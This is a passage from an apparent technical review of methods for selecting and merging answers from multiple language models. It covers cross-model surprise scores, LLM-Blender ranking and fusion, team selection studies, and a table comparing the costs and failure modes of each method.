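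Surprise works best on MMLU, where one or two tokens often decide whether the answer is right. When Qwen-7B read OLMo-7B's answers, its surprise had an AUROC of 0.896. In a long solution to a mathematics problem, one wrong number has little effect on the average surprise. On GSM8K, having the second model solve the problem and checking whether the answers matched worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.898 over a slightly smaller set of pairs. This takes more compute because the second model has to write a solution.

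The signal can also be worse than chance. When Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.847 for Mistral's own uncertainty. Gorbett and Jana think the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge. A second model that has learned the same falsehood won't assign it a low probability, and voting fails on shared errors for the same reason.

As with Xiao's predictor, these AUROCs are weak evidence about choosing among several models' answers, where wording would matter more. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that surprise can penalise a correct answer for unexpected phrasing, and Awuni and colleagues found that judges can predict the words of their own family's answers much more easily. A selector that picks the least surprising answer would therefore tend to favour models from the second model's family. Surprise seems more useful for deciding when to ask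 a stronger model, which Gorbett and Jana also tested.

### Merging answers

*LLM-BLENDER* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) was an early system trained to choose among many models' answers and then merge the best ones. Eleven open models of the time, such as Vicuna and Alpaca, answered 110,000 instructions. A ranker with 400 million parameters learned to pick the better of two answers to an instruction, and during training the better answer was the one more similar to a reference answer. For a new instruction, the ranker compares all 55 pairs of answers in both orders, which takes 110 comparisons. Another version uses fewer comparisons by keeping a current winner and comparing it with each remaining answer in turn. A second model, with 3 billion parameters, then reads the top three answers and writes a new one.

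ChatGPT ranked the results, with 1 as the best rank. The best single model had an average rank of 3.90, the ranker's choice 3.20 and the merged answer 3.01, so most of the improvement came from choosing rather than merging. The merged answers may have had an advantage in style. The merging model was trained to imitate the reference answers, many of which ChatGPT or GPT-4 had written, and ChatGPT was given those references when it ranked the results.

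Jiang and colleagues didn't test the system on unseen models. The same 11 models wrote the answers for training and testing, so the ranker could have learned which models tend to write better answers.

More recent results depend heavily on which models are in the pool. In *You're Hired*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran LLM-Blender with teams of four models chosen from ten fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. TruthfulQA has questions about common misconceptions, and MBPP has short programming tasks.

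| Team | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, no merging | 65.6% | 59.3% | 47.0% |
| Four random models | 59.8% | 48.0% | 53.8% |
| The four most accurate models | 73.9% | 51.9% | 47.0% |
| The four with the most varied descriptions | 48.5% | 62.1% | 57.5% |

The team of the four most accurate models beat the best single model by 8 points on grade-school mathematics but fell 7 points short on TruthfulQA. The varied team showed the opposite pattern. If Cao and colleagues used the 2023 ranker without retraining it, these results also test the ranker on models it wasn't trained on. But without a retrained ranker for comparison, they don't show how much worse it performs on new models.

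A current language model can also merge answers without further training. Oracle accuracy is not an upper limit for merging, because the model can combine a correct first half from one answer with a correct second half from another. It can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents*, Zhang and colleagues found that adding an inaccurate model's answers can lower the merged accuracy. They also found that the most accurate model is often not the best one to add, since the merging model may already have the information in its answers. They constructed an extreme example in which two models' answers are each useless alone, but the merging model can work out the right answer by combining both with its own information.

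Zhang and colleagues use a few hundred labelled questions to choose the team of models. Trying every team would be impractical, since 20 candidates make 15,504 possible teams of five. Their faster methods add one model at a time. When a new model appears, someone has to repeat at least part of this search, because the new model's value depends on the rest of the team and on the model that merges the answers.

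### The methods compared

All of these methods except the vote also have to read the candidate answers, which adds to the cost of generating them.

| Method | Labels needed | Extra cost per question | What can go wrong when a new model joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | None | Almost none | A weak model, or one that shares the others' errors, can turn a right majority into a wrong one |
| Weighted verifiers, Weaver | Right answers to about 1% to 5% of the questions | Up to 33 readings of each answer, or one with the small scorer | Thresholds and weights no longer fit; the small scorer may need retraining |
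| Weighted verifiers, FUSE | None | One reading of each answer by every verifier | It can refit itself, but needs many answers and can mistake a shared taste in style for accuracy |
| Second model's surprise | None | One quick reading of each answer | Unfamiliar wording can look like an error |
| Merging | None for a prompted model, a few hundred questions to choose a team, 100,000 reference answers for LLM-Blender | One long reading and a new answer; up to 110 comparisons first in LLM-Blender | A weak model's answers can mislead the merging model, and the best team may change |
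| LLM judge | None to run, possibly thousands to check for bias | One call, or 72 long ones for three candidates in Kwok and colleagues' method | The judge may favour a relative or miss a stronger model's errors |
| Learned verifier | Often thousands; about 10,000 per generator for Xiao and colleagues | About a second or less per answer for small verifiers | Scores may be too high or low for the new model, or miss kinds of error that were not in the training data |
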